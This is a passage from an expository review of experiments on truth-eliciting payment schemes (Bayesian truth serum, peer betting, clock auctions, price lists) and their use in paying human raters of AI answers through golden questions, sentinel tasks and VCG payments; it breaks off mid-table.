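Experiments with the Bayesian truth serum have had better results than the Halloween game, but in most of them participants were told that a scientific method would detect or reward honest answers, not how it worked. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and compares it to a psychology technique in which researchers connect people to a fake lie detector. He argues that such experiments test the announcement and reveal little about the payment rule.

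The closest of these experiments to AI rating is Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), which tested fourteen incentive schemes on online workers rating the quality of web content. Accuracy improved under the schemes that combined money with asking workers to think about their peers' answers, including the serum. According to Lehmann, workers who read the serum text were more accurate than those paid by a proper scoring rule. They almost certainly weren't responding to the formula, because they couldn't calculate a geometric mean of predictions that others hadn't made yet. But they could understand that honest answers would supposedly earn more and that they should consider what others would say, and either idea could have made them look at the content more carefully.

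Gao and colleagues cite a survey of 2,155 American academic psychologists as an earlier test of the serum. The survey asked about ten questionable research practices. Some participants read that the researchers would give more to a charity of the participant's choice if the answers were truthful, as judged by an algorithm published in *Science*. They received a link to the article but no explanation of the scoring. The others read only that the researchers would make a donation.

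Admissions were higher in the first group for most practices. In that group, 22.5 percent said they had stopped collecting data early because they had found the result they wanted, compared with 15.6 percent in the second group. The shares who admitted presenting an unexpected finding as predicted were 35 and 27 percent. Only those two differences remained statistically significant after a correction for testing ten practices at once. Falsifying data was admitted by 1.7 percent of the first group and 0.6 percent of the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

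As Lehmann points out, the announcement was not quite true, because the serum makes honesty the best choice only if everyone else is honest. The survey also asked what share of offenders would admit to each practice, so the researchers evidently expected some people to lie.

### A coin flip that the serum can't judge

In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) tested the serum on tasks where they knew what honest answers should look like overall. They asked online workers to flip a coin five times in private and report the results, and paid them a cent for every head they reported. About half the workers also read that an algorithm developed by MIT researchers would measure their truthfulness, and that the top third would receive an extra 50 cents. Tails made up 43 percent of reported flips without this message and 47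 percent with it, which closes more than half the gap to the expected 50 percent.

The serum's logic barely applies to this task. It assumes that a person can infer something about other people's answers from her own honest answer, but a worker can't infer anything about other people's coin flips from her own. Frank and colleagues found that workers who reported more heads expected more heads from others, and they take this as evidence that the assumption holds. But a worker who invents heads probably also suspects others of inventing them. That link comes from cheating, and it gives a worker whose coin landed on tails no reason to expect that tails will score well. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the message.

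In a second experiment, with dice, one group read the message and another also saw the serum's score for each possible answer while choosing. Both reported more honestly than a group that had neither, but seeing the scores made no significant difference to how often people reported each number. Frank and colleagues concede that the threat of an honesty-measuring algorithm may explain the improvement in the group that didn't see scores.

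Better evidence for the serum comes from Weaver and Prelec, who gave people lists of names and terms and asked which ones they recognized. A third of the items didn't exist, so claiming to recognize them was a sign of carelessness or dishonesty. In their first experiment, which had 133 participants, some people earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize. This payment had little effect on those who had also heard that the serum rewarded honesty. They claimed fewer invented items than the control group did and about as many real ones, and they took almost a minute longer over the questionnaire.

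This experiment also used the announcement, but in a later one, Weaver and Prelec paid people by the serum without telling them that honesty would earn them more. Participants saw their scores during the survey and claimed to recognize fewer invented items as it progressed. They seem to have learned from the scores to be more honest. Lehmann considers this weak evidence, but there is little other evidence about the serum itself.

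The Halloween players also learned from feedback, but they learned to misreport. A likely reason for the difference is that each player could see two or three partners and a payment table that made it easy to spot a better deal for everyone. Someone answering a survey about unfamiliar names sees no partners or payment table, only that some answers score badly. If so, the serum works best when people can't see enough to coordinate, but then they also can't check that it is fair and have to trust that it is.

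### How far does the announcement go?

Lehmann concludes from a handful of studies that people's reports improve slightly but reliably when they are told that honesty pays. The effect depends on the question. In one study he reviewed, telling people this did not change what they said about their health, well-being and language skills, though it made them slightly less likely to keep an answer the researchers had preselected. In another, it changed the answers to four of seven philosophical questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect.

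Paying raters this way seems to help most when they have a reason to distort their answers. Lehmann describes an experiment in which 40 percent of students voted to give money to a good cause when the vote counted, and 81 percent said they would when it didn't. Telling students about the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method of this kind, lowered the second figure to 66 percent. Warning them that people tend to overstate their generosity worked just as well and required no scoring.

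Danz and colleagues told students that honesty was best under the binarized scoring rule, which was true for anyone who wanted the best chance of the prize. With the serum, the same claim is true only if the other raters are honest and the theory's assumptions hold, and the payer can't promise either. Lehmann calls the method "potentially deceptive" and warns that people may stop believing such statements if researchers overuse them. Raters who do the work for months would have more opportunity than survey participants to find out whether the claim is true.

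Many of these experiments also changed the payment rule they were meant to test. Frank and colleagues, like Weaver and Prelec in their first experiment, gave a fixed bonus to the top third of scorers, which turns the task into a contest. A participant trying to reach the top third may prefer an answer with a small chance of a very high score to one with a higher average score, so the proof that honesty is an equilibrium no longer applies.

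Recent work has done little to fill the gap. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) offered a $5 "honesty bonus" to online participants who scored in the top tenth on a simplified version of the truth serum, but it did so to get thoughtful answers about fairness, not to test the serum. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) proposes a peer-based payment for rankings. Its human data are existing rankings of sushi, which the analysis treats as truthful and compares with simulated random ones, so nobody had a chance to respond to the payment. Other researchers have turned to language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train them, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the truth serum to them.

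### Betting on other people's answers

Lehmann blames much of the lack of evidence on complexity, because researchers can't test how people respond to a rule that they can't explain to them. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, offer a rule simple enough to explain in full. It works for yes-or-no questions:

1. The payer announces what share of people she expects to say "yes", say 44 percent.
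2. Everyone answers.
3. If 50 percent say "yes", each person who said "yes" gains 6 pence and each person who said "no" loses 6 pence. If only 40 percent do, those who said "yes" lose 4 pence and the others gain 4.
4. If everybody gives the same answer, the payer cancels all the bets.

The reasoning is the same as for the truth serum. If a person's honest answer is "yes", she has reason to think "yes" is more common than the announced figure, so she should bet on "yes". But she answers only one question, and she can work out what she could win or lose.

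In their first experiment, 210 students saw pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls and guessed which box the experimenters had secretly selected. Before guessing, they could draw a ball from the selected box if they first counted the zeros in a grid of digits. Students paid by peer betting did the counting 14 to 16 percentage points more often than students on flat pay. Paying for correct guesses, which requires the payer to know the answer, raised the rate by 23 points. Judging from the sample sizes, only four of the 210 students failed the closing quiz question about the payments, so the rule seems understandable.

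Peer betting got more students to do the work. Those who had drawn a ball usually reported the box it pointed to, even on flat pay, and so were mostly honest, like the people who played the Halloween game alone. For a company whose raters are careless but not deceitful, getting more of them to do the work may be more useful than making them more honest.

In the second experiment, UK students said whether they had been in situations that went against COVID-19 guidance, such as standing too close to someone in a queue. The announced figure was the share who had said "true" the week before. Peer betting raised the rate of "true" answers by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 or 9 in the second. Showing the previous week's figure to students on flat pay had no clear effect, so the figure alone doesn't explain the increase. When the question was whether something had happened at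 least twice instead of at least once, there was no obvious difference.

Baillon and colleagues interpret the extra admissions as honesty, which is plausible because people tend to underreport behavior that others disapprove of, but they couldn't check this. A student would also have earned more by saying "true", whatever she had done that week, if she expected the figure to rise, perhaps because the betting would encourage more people to say "true".

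The rule doesn't prevent coordination either. Unanimous answers earn nothing, but the bets go ahead if even one person dissents. If the announced figure is 44 percent and 99 of 100 people say "true", each of the 99 gains 55 pence, far more than they would normally earn by answering honestly.

Asking raters to compare two AI answers would raise a further problem. If the company shuffles the order, it would naturally announce that it expects 50 percent of raters to prefer the first answer. But a rater who has read both may see that most people will prefer the first, even if she doesn't. If she expects 70 percent of her peers to choose it, she would gain 20 points by betting on it and lose 20 by voting honestly for the second. Peer betting then pays raters for guessing the majority. To prevent this, the company would have to announce a separate expected share for each pair of answers, which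 would require knowing roughly how raters will vote before asking them.

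## Do explanation, practice or simpler designs restore honest reports?

Most participants in these experiments could state the payment rule, but many still misreported under it. A payer could redesign the task so that the honest choice is easier to see, explain the rule better, or give people practice. A simpler option is to tell people that honesty pays best and leave out the formula. Economists have tried all four, mostly on students.

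### Why people stop near their value when the price rises

In an ascending clock auction, the price starts low and rises steadily. Each bidder quits when she likes, and the last one left wins at the price where her final rival quit. Choosing in advance when to quit is in effect the same as submitting a bid in a second-price auction, so theory predicts the same behavior in both. But people bid much closer to what the item is worth to them in the clock auction.

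Bidders need less reasoning in a clock auction than in a sealed-bid auction. When the clock price passes $10, a bidder who values the object at $10 only has to notice that winning would now lose her money. In a sealed-bid auction, she has to go through the possible rival bids and see that bidding $11 never does better than bidding $10 against any of them. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, calls this contingent reasoning and defines the mechanisms that don't require it.

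Honesty obviously dominates another strategy if, from the first moment the two call for different actions, the worst possible result of honesty is at least as good as the best possible result of deviating. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if honesty obviously dominates every other strategy for every participant.

The sealed-bid auction fails this test. If the item is worth $10 to a bidder, bids of $10 and $11 differ as soon as the bidder submits them. The worst result of bidding $10 is to lose and earn nothing, while the best result of bidding $11 is to win for almost nothing and make almost $10. A bid of $10 would have won at the same low price, but seeing that takes contingent reasoning.

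The ascending auction passes this test. When the price is $8, a bidder who deviates quits and earns nothing, while staying in until $10 can't lose money. When the price is $10.50, a bidder who deviates stays in and earns nothing at best, while quitting is certain to earn nothing.

Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University, who played in groups of four for ten rounds of each game. Besides ordinary auctions, they played auctions with a random surcharge of up to $3, which were probably new to them. They also divided up four cash prizes worth at most $1.25 each. In the sealed version of that game, each student ranked the prizes, and the computer took the students in order of priority and gave each one their highest-ranked remaining prize. In the step-by-step version, students took turns picking a prize. The instructions didn't recommend a strategy for any game.

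| Game and measure of error | Rounds | Sealed version | Step-by-step version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction, average price error | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Auction with surcharge, average price error | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Prize game, share of games with a wrong outcome | 1–5 | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| | 6–10 | 28.9% | 6.7% |

The price error is the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. The errors in the sealed auctions were large compared with the profit of about $4 that an honest winner could expect. In the prize game, 29 percent of the ranked lists were wrong, although students only had to put amounts of money in order. The most common mistake was ranking the second-best prize first.

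### Is it the live bidding that helps?

In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch argue that people learn the best strategy from feedback, and that much depends on how the auction presents it. They reran Li's auctions in Berlin and added three formats that fall between the sealed bid and the live clock, with about 70 students in each format. In one of these, students submitted sealed bids and then watched the auction play out on a clock, leaving automatically when the price reached their bid. This is still a sealed-bid auction, and it isn't obviously strategy-proof.

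After the first three rounds, watching the clock accounted for about half of the improvement from sealed bids to the live auction. Seeing how many rivals remained during live bidding accounted for almost 40 percent. Bidding live itself, the only one of these features that Li's theory requires, accounted for 12 percent, which wasn't statistically significant. In the plain sealed-bid auction, about 40 percent of bids were more than €1 too high, compared with fewer than 20 percent in every other format.

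Live bidding did help in the first round, when average errors were €6 to €10, compared with €12 to €15 for sealed bids. That difference would matter to a company whose raters each do a single batch of work, but much less to one whose raters do the job for months.

The Berlin results don't explain the prize game, which has no clock. Still, meeting Li's criterion doesn't guarantee an improvement. Other economists tested uniform rationing, a rule for dividing a fixed supply among people who want different amounts, and an obviously strategy-proof version did not improve performance.

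A live auction also needs several people online at the same time, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but awkward for raters who work alone at different hours. A company could avoid this problem by collecting sealed bids over a day and later showing each rater a short animation of how the auction went.

### A clock for one person

In *Is There a Better Way to Elicit Valuations than the BDM?*, Brown, Liu and Tsoi compare the BDM mechanism with simpler equivalents, including one that uses a descending price clock. Suppose a seller has the $2 card, and a computer has secretly drawn a price between $0 and $6. The clock's price starts at $6 and falls. If it reaches the secret price before she leaves, she sells at that price. Otherwise, she keeps the card and collects $2.

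When the clock shows $4, leaving earns her $2, and staying until it shows $2 earns her at least as much. Once the clock falls below $2, staying earns her at most the $2 she would get by leaving. Honesty is therefore obviously dominant, even without rivals.

The clock's drawback is that the payer learns less. The clock stops at the secret price, so the payer learns the seller's exact value only if the seller leaves before then. With a $2 card and all prices equally likely, an honest seller leaves first only a third of the time. Otherwise, the payer learns only that the seller's value is no higher than the price. An ascending auction similarly doesn't reveal how high the winner, who values the item most, would have gone.

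The payer could fix this by running the clock to the end and revealing the price afterwards. But a seller who left at $4 might then discover that she had already sold at $6. Leaving early would therefore have a tempting best case, and honesty would no longer be obviously dominant. The Berlin results suggest that losing obvious dominance might not matter much in practice.

Missing information can also make a clock look better than it is. In an experiment on eliciting probabilities, the clock version was more accurate partly because participants followed the dominant strategy more often and partly because the clock cut off some naive answers before they were recorded.

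### Asking for choices instead of numbers

People may find it easier to choose between two things than to say how much one of them is worth to them. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares the two tasks. In a choice task, someone might pick between a certain $15 and a 60 percent chance of $30. In a valuation task, she states the certain amount she considers as good as the gamble. The answers should agree, but they often appear not to.

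A multiple price list turns a valuation into a series of choices, like the 100-row version of the BDM for probabilities. For the $2 card, one row would offer a choice between keeping the card and selling it for $1, the next would raise the price to $1.50, and so on up to $6. The experimenter would then carry out the choice in one random row. Healy notes in *Explaining the BDM* that participants only have to avoid options that are plainly worse than others on offer. *Belief Elicitation Using Binary-Choice Lists* reports that no method can obtain the same information under weaker assumptions.

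People still make mistakes on these lists. Some switch back and forth, for example by agreeing to sell at $2.50, refusing at $3 and agreeing again at $3.50. Others never switch. *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation* treats both patterns as signs of high error rates. In a choice experiment in South Africa, question order also affected the answers enough to distort conclusions about what people wanted.

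The format can also change the level of the answers. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* reports five studies with 2,941 people, in which price lists produced lower values than open-ended questions. The BDM also implied less demand than the researchers saw when they offered people a real purchase at a fixed price. A company that switched its raters from open-ended questions to price lists could mistake the effect of the format for a change in the raters' preferences.

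A single yes-or-no question seems to work better. In *Induced-Value Tests of Contingent Valuation Elicitation Mechanisms*, where the experimenters knew each participant's honest answer, this format produced the fewest deviations from honest answers. But one answer shows only whether a person's value is above or below one price. The payer can't simply use that answer to choose a second price to ask about, because a seller who expects a higher offer after refusing $3 has a reason to refuse it even if $3 would be acceptable.

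The payer can instead ask each rater about one randomly chosen price and combine the answers. If 100 raters consider each price, the payer can estimate the share who would accept it with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to show how strongly the group prefers one answer to another, but the payer learns little about any one rater.

### Telling people that honesty is best

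Adding a sentence of advice is much easier than redesigning a payment. In an experiment at Osaka University, groups of three students bid for two identical objects in a Vickrey auction, the version of the second-price auction for several objects. They first took a 17-question quiz on the rules, and most got every answer right. The experimenters then gave some groups written advice that they could maximize their earnings by bidding their values, whatever the others bid. They also told these groups to consider carefully whether the advice was true, and that they were free to ignore it.

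The advice raised the share of honest bids from 20.6 to 46.9 percent. Overbids fell from 63 to 45 percent and underbids from 16 to 8 percent. The effect barely faded over 25 rounds. But more than half of the bids were still wrong, even though the bidders knew the rules, had their values on the screen and had just read what to do.

Some students may have followed the advice only because an experimenter gave it. To measure this, the researchers gave the same advice in an auction where winners paid their own bids. The advice was false in that auction, and it raised the share of honest bids by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers treat the difference between the two effects, about 24 points, as the part of the original effect that obedience doesn't explain.

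That may be too generous. When winners pay their own bids, students can easily see that bidding their full value leaves no profit, so they had a good reason to reject the advice. In the Vickrey auction, a student who couldn't tell whether the advice was true might have deferred to the experimenter. But the advice worked better on students with perfect quiz scores, which suggests that understanding played some part. A payer may not mind if a rater reports honestly only out of deference, but that rater may stop if a colleague claims to have found a better strategy.

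More explanation can also reduce honesty. In *The effectiveness of top-down advice in strategy-proof mechanisms*, Guillen and Hakimov (2018) asked first-year economics students about their preferences among three topics, then ran a field experiment with them using Top Trading Cycles, a mechanism that assigns places through mutually beneficial swaps. Telling students that honesty was their best strategy increased truth-telling, but describing the mechanism in detail reduced it.

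A description may fail because it explains the procedure without making the advantage of honesty visible. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, study a two-step alternative that they call a menu description. The first step uses everyone else's reports to work out which outcomes are available to a participant. The second uses her own report to give her the one she likes best. Described like this, a second-price auction becomes:

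1. The highest bid from the other bidders sets your price.
2. You buy at that price if your bid says the object is worth more to you than that, and otherwise you don't.

Someone reading this description can see that her bid doesn't affect the price, and that a false bid would only make the auction choose wrongly for her. Gonczarowski and colleagues provide menu descriptions for Top Trading Cycles and for deferred acceptance, another common matching procedure. These results are theoretical, so they don't establish how many people would act on such a description. Even people who are told the conclusion outright may not act on it, since over half of the Osaka students' bids were wrong after they had read it.

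People can bid accurately even under the BDM. *Testing Willingness to Pay Elicitation Mechanisms in the Field* reports an experiment in Uganda in which 86 percent of participants bid optimally for a voucher of known value. The researchers varied how people responded, when they learned the price and what they knew about the range of prices, but none of this made much difference. By contrast, only 17 percent of students selling $2 cards made the optimal offer at their first attempt. Because results under the BDM vary this much, the student figures may not hold in other settings, and a company has reason to test its own instructions.

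### What people learn from practice

Practice in a sealed-bid auction can lead bidders to overbid. The Berlin students mostly underbid at first in every format, but only those in the plain sealed-bid auction later overbid systematically. Their errors shrank as this happened, as errors had in Ohio, so a payer who tracked only the size of the errors would have missed the new bias.

Practice in an easier game may carry over to a harder one. Ronald Harstad found in a 2000 study that bidders who had first played ascending auctions applied some of what they had learned to sealed-bid ones. He also tried a list format, in which bidders marked each price as acceptable or unacceptable and the highest acceptable price became their bid. Many of them underbid, bids varied widely, and experience with the list helped less in later sealed-bid auctions than experience with ascending ones. So breaking a bid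 into yes-or-no decisions probably isn't enough, and people seem to learn more from watching a price pass their value.

Harstad's evidence comes from small samples: five groups in second-price auctions and three in ascending ones. But the idea would suit remote raters, because a company could let each of them practice in clock auctions against simulated rivals. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that in live auctions with visible exits, students bid more accurately after a round in which a rival had quit within €2 of their own value. Including such close exits in practice may therefore help, but they noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, so it needs a proper test.

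Ascending and sealed-bid auctions have the same best strategy, so bidders can more easily apply what they learn in one to the other. Raters paid by a scoring rule would need a different exercise. Just showing them the results of their reports could make them less honest, as happened with the Pittsburgh students who saw their chances of winning after each round.

### Would higher stakes help?

Li repeated the prize game with 404 new students, who played only once for prizes worth up to $15, twelve times the earlier amounts. In the ranking version, 40 percent of games ended with a wrong outcome, compared with 8 percent when students took turns. These rates weren't significantly different from the 44 and 17 percent in the first round of the low-stakes games. A third of the students in the ranking version submitted a wrong list, which cost them $2.30 on average.

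In the induced-value tests that favored yes-or-no questions, participants' votes didn't differ systematically between real and imaginary payments. Announced loss multipliers did reduce overbidding in second-price auctions, but McGee and Levin later found much smaller effects in ascending auctions, which makes sense if most bidders there already knew when to stop.

Simplifying the prize game reduced errors far more than multiplying the prizes by twelve, and it costs less. However, none of these experiments put anything close to a month's income at risk.

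### Should a payer leave out the formula?

Simply telling students that honesty pays best worked better than a full explanation, both in Pittsburgh and in Guillen and Hakimov's study. For a company with thousands of remote raters, a single true sentence is about the easiest remedy to provide, and it takes seconds to read.

The sentence has to be true, so a company can't safely use it with peer prediction, where honesty may not pay if other raters are dishonest. Combining two payments can also make it false. Suppose a rater earns one bonus for choosing the better answer and another for stating her confidence accurately. If she dislikes risk, she may distort one report to insure herself against losing the other bonus. Some economists therefore first work out which questions they can pay for without creating such conflicts, so they can honestly tell participants that truthful answers pay best.

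If raters never see the formula, though, its details can't motivate them, so the company may not need one. The formula does make the company's statement true, and it rewards accurate raters over time. But the online participants in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* did at least as well when the researchers simply asked for their beliefs. A company might therefore get similar reports by paying a flat rate and asking for honest answers, and it would have no formula to hide.

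Raters may reasonably want to know how the company calculates their pay, even though withholding the formula isn't the same as lying about it. They depend on this income, while students in a laboratory risk only an hour and a few dollars. A rater who doesn't know the formula can't check her pay, dispute an error or judge whether the job is worth taking. One compromise would be to put the short statement in the instructions and the full formula on a page that anyone can open. Hardly any of the Pittsburgh students asked for the details when they could, but more raters would probably look because they have more at stake.

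Trust is a further problem, because organizers have wrongly made this promise before. Li recounts that when Google began selling internet advertising by auction, it claimed that its format was strategy-proof and invoked Nobel Prize-winning economics. The claim was false, apparently by mistake. Li argues that participants who don't understand a mechanism may be right to doubt such announcements.

Simpler mechanisms reduce errors and also require less trust in the organizer. Li proves that the obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are exactly those an organizer can run using only promises that each participant can check for herself. In a sealed-bid auction, a dishonest seller who sees a bid of $10 could invent a rival bid of $9.90, and the winner would never know. A bidder who suspected this would have a reason to bid less than her value. In an ascending auction, the seller could also invent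 rivals, but the bidder's best strategy would still be to quit at her value. A scoring rule with a hidden formula is much harder to check, because a rater would have to trust both the formula and the company's record of which answers were correct.

### What happens when raters compare notes?

Even if raters believe the statement at first, they will see their pay and talk about it, which could easily mislead them. Suppose two raters each judge ten claims that are 80 percent likely to be true, and the company pays them by the binarized scoring rule. One honestly reports 80 percent every time, and the other always reports 100 percent.

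The second rater is certain to win the prize on each of the eight claims that turn out to be true and has no chance on the two false ones, so they can expect 8 prizes. The honest rater has a 96 percent chance on each true claim and a 36 percent chance on each false one, so they can expect 8.4. But if the raters compare results claim by claim, exaggerating looks better on eight of the ten.

An honest rater and an exaggerator couldn't easily tell which approach pays better by comparing their total winnings. The incentives are flat, meaning honesty earns only slightly more, so luck would hide the difference for a long time. Each would have to judge more than 700 claims before the honest rater's expected lead was twice its standard error. Until then, a forum post by an exaggerator on a lucky run could persuade more people than the company's instructions.

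A company could show raters only a monthly total. They would see fewer misleading comparisons, but the payment would be harder to check and so harder to trust. Or the company could show the payments for both possible outcomes of each claim, including what an exaggerated report would have earned if the claim had turned out the other way. That might prevent the mistake, or it might encourage hedging, as the full tables seem to have done in Pittsburgh. The experiments in which a bare statement worked were too short to show whether raters would still believe it after several months of pay.

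None of these remedies eliminates the bias toward a question's default answer. Zihlmann found this bias in settings including the laboratory, sports betting and official surveys of expected inflation.

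## What do payment schemes for AI feedback assume about raters?

Each payment scheme proposed for AI feedback comes with a proof that assumes something about what raters want, what they know and how well they can reason about the payment rule. Researchers have tested very few of these schemes on real raters.

### How companies pay and check raters now

Major AI companies employ teams of full-time annotators, according to *Users as Annotators*. Accounts differ on how companies maintain the quality of ratings. Liu, Cai and colleagues describe an honor code backed by expert checks, while *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* states that many large systems tie pay to accuracy or to audited tasks, citing a 2018 survey of online piecework. Companies can also remove raters. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, a rating platform, and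 complained about people who cheated and then "got kicked off and didn't get paid". These are academic summaries and one anecdote, so they don't show how common each practice is.

The threat of removal gives a rater on flat pay the equivalent of a bonus contract in which the bonus is future work. But if she doesn't know what gets raters removed, she may guess what the checkers want instead of reporting her own judgment.

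Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *How Humans Help LLMs* that the industry relies heavily on expert checks, but argue that these checks suit preference data badly. If 60 percent of people would choose answer A, and a careful rater and a careful expert each choose by their own taste, they will agree on only 52 percent of such pairs. A rater who flips a coin will agree with the expert on 50 percent. The company would have to check about 2,500 pairs before that two-point difference was twice its standard error.

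Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether raters agree with themselves. In the simplest case, a careful rater with stable preferences makes the same choice when she sees the same pair again, while one who chooses at random does so half the time, so a few repeats can tell them apart. But a rater who always picks the longer answer will also pass this check.

Some raters aren't paid at all. ChatGPT occasionally shows its users two responses and asks which they prefer. *Users as Annotators* points out that the company can't plant golden questions among questions that users write themselves, and proposes generating the two responses with a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer about as often as most people do, say 70 percent of the time, while careless users should choose it about half the time. The company can then discard the careless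 users' choices. Users don't have to understand the method for it to work, but someone who likes the weaker model's style will look careless.

### A bonus for passing hidden checks

Liu, Cai and colleagues analyze a contract that pays a rater a base wage plus a fixed bonus for passing the golden questions. This contract is easy to explain to her, but they also assume that she picks the level of care that suits her best. To do that, she has to know roughly how her chance of passing depends on her care.

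Suppose a rater must get at least 80 out of 100 golden questions right to earn a 50-cent bonus. If she is careful and averages 90 percent, she will pass 99.9 percent of the time. If she relaxes and averages 86 percent, she will still pass about 96 percent of the time. Relaxing lowers her expected bonus by less than two cents, so a shrewd rater will relax. Adding more golden questions while keeping the pass mark at 80 percent makes passing even safer at either level of accuracy, which lets her accuracy fall closer to 80 percent.

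The company can respond by moving the threshold close to the level of care it wants. But then a rater who works as hard as the company wants will sometimes fail through bad luck. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, with n golden questions, the variance of the pass-or-fail result falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), and that no choice of threshold and wages can improve on this rate in general. If good raters usually pass, that variance is close to their chance of failing. Suppose a good rater has a 10 percent chance of missing her bonus with 25 golden questions. At this rate, she would still have about a 4 percent chance of missing it with 100. If raters never adjusted their effort to the contract, the chance would fall exponentially, to roughly one in 10,000.

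The company's shortfall, compared with what it would achieve if it could see each rater's effort, shrinks at the same slow rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues find that the company does better with a linear contract, which pays in proportion to the average quality of the checked work. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no other contract makes it shrink faster. The rater also doesn't have to estimate how far she is from a threshold, because each correct golden question earns her the same amount.

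The bonus contract performs poorly in theory because the theory assumes shrewd raters. A rater who thinks "any of these could be the check, so I'd better read them all" will be more careful than the theory predicts. Misunderstanding the incentives could therefore help the company, whereas it rarely helps under a scoring rule or an auction.

### What the Prolific experiment tested

Liu, Cai and colleagues also tried golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person saw nine pairs of AI answers, including two golden questions, and chose the safer answer in each pair. The researchers paid each person £1, plus 50 pence if they got both golden questions right. They told participants that "the bonus is awarded ONLY if you correctly answer the Attention Check Question", and that this question looked similar to the others.

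Half the participants saw two ordinary-looking pairs of responses for which a reward model assigned a probability of more than 99.99 percent to one answer. The other 45 participants saw the same pairs with an added line that identified each as an attention check and told them which response to select.

The outcome of interest was accuracy on the other seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

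| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Labeled | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that hidden golden questions identify good raters better. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The gaps differ by only 4 points, and one question is worth 14 points of a person's score. Even if half of each group had passed, the standard error of that difference would be about 5 points.

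The experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because all 90 people could earn it and nobody worked for flat pay. Someone who had found both labeled questions could earn nothing more by reading the other pairs, yet the people who passed still got 90 percent of those pairs right. This is only a hint about their motivation, since they may not have known how many labeled questions to expect and the pairs were fairly easy. But many of them were probably doing the work because they had agreed to.

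If a company reuses a small set of golden questions, raters can also compare the questions they were given and work out which ones are golden. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend having between a few tens and a hundred golden questions.

### When an AI assistant does most of the work

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* also calculates how expensive it becomes to pay for accuracy when a rater's AI assistant is nearly always right. In its model, the assistant is wrong with probability p. When it is wrong, the rater either accepts its suggestion or catches the error, which she is more likely to do if she makes an effort.

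Suppose a rater's chance of catching an error equals her effort e, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that effort costs her the equivalent of 10e² cents per task. The assistant makes an error with probability p, and the company pays her a bonus of R cents for each correct answer. More effort raises her expected bonus at the rate Rp and her cost at the rate 20e, so she chooses the effort at which the two rates are equal. To get her to catch half of the errors, the company has to offer R = 10/p cents. It also pays that bonus on almost every task, because the assistant is usually right without her help.

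The paper instead proposes planting sentinel tasks, on which the company makes the assistant give a wrong answer, and paying the rater a bonus only for catching those errors. If 5 percent of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is $2, the rater again does best by catching half the errors. The bonuses cost the company an average of 5 cents per task.

| Assistant's error rate | Bonus per correct answer | Average cost per task | Average cost per task with sentinels |
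|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 | $0.95 | $0.05 |
| 5% | $2 | $1.95 | $0.05 |
| 1% | $10 | $9.95 | $0.05 |

The paper proves that every payment based only on accuracy eventually has this problem, though a well-chosen bonus curve can slow the rise in cost. The proof covers ordinary golden questions, since a rater can pass most of them by accepting the suggestion. It also covers payment for agreeing with other raters, who may all be accepting the same suggestion.

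The solution depends on the model's assumption that raters know the share of sentinels, the bonus, the assistant's error rate and how much their own effort improves their chance of catching errors. Real raters would have to learn most of this from experience, but a rater who accepts every suggestion never notices an error. She could go on believing that the assistant is almost perfect and that checking is pointless, much as overbidders in auctions rarely see what their mistake costs them. Telling raters that one suggestion in 20 is deliberately wrong would probably help.

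The rule also has a loophole when there are only two possible answers, because the right answer on a sentinel task is always the one the assistant didn't suggest. A rater who reversed every suggestion without reading anything would collect every bonus and ruin the rest of the data. The model excludes this strategy because its raters can only catch an error or accept the suggestion. A company could close the loophole by adding golden questions on which the assistant is right, and paying only raters who do well on both kinds.

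So far, the evidence for sentinels comes from simulations. The scheme cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 80 percent on data from an election survey and 70 percent on data from a study of proteins. The simulated workers chose their effort by the model's own formula, so these savings depend on real workers choosing theirs the same way.

### Charging people for their influence

The bonus contract and the sentinel scheme are designed for raters who would rather not work hard. Other schemes are designed for people who care how the model turns out and might lie to influence the result. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine several groups sharing one fine-tuned model, such as departments in a company or hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model describing its preferences. The provider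 trains the model to maximize the groups' total value, minus a penalty for differing from the original model.

Without payments, exaggeration usually pays. If a group sees at least some value in the answer it likes least, it can always do better by claiming to see less. Sun and colleagues prevent this with a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each group for the harm its report does to the others:

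payment = others' total value if the group had not taken part − others' total value now that it has

Both totals include the penalty for drift. The second-price auction is a special case. If the winner had not taken part, the second-highest bidder would have won the object, so the winner pays that bidder's value.

Suppose one group cares about safety, another cares about humor, there are three possible models, and the drift penalty is negligible. The last column shows what the safety group would have to pay for each model.

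| Model | Value to safety group | Value to humor group | Total value | Price to safety group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
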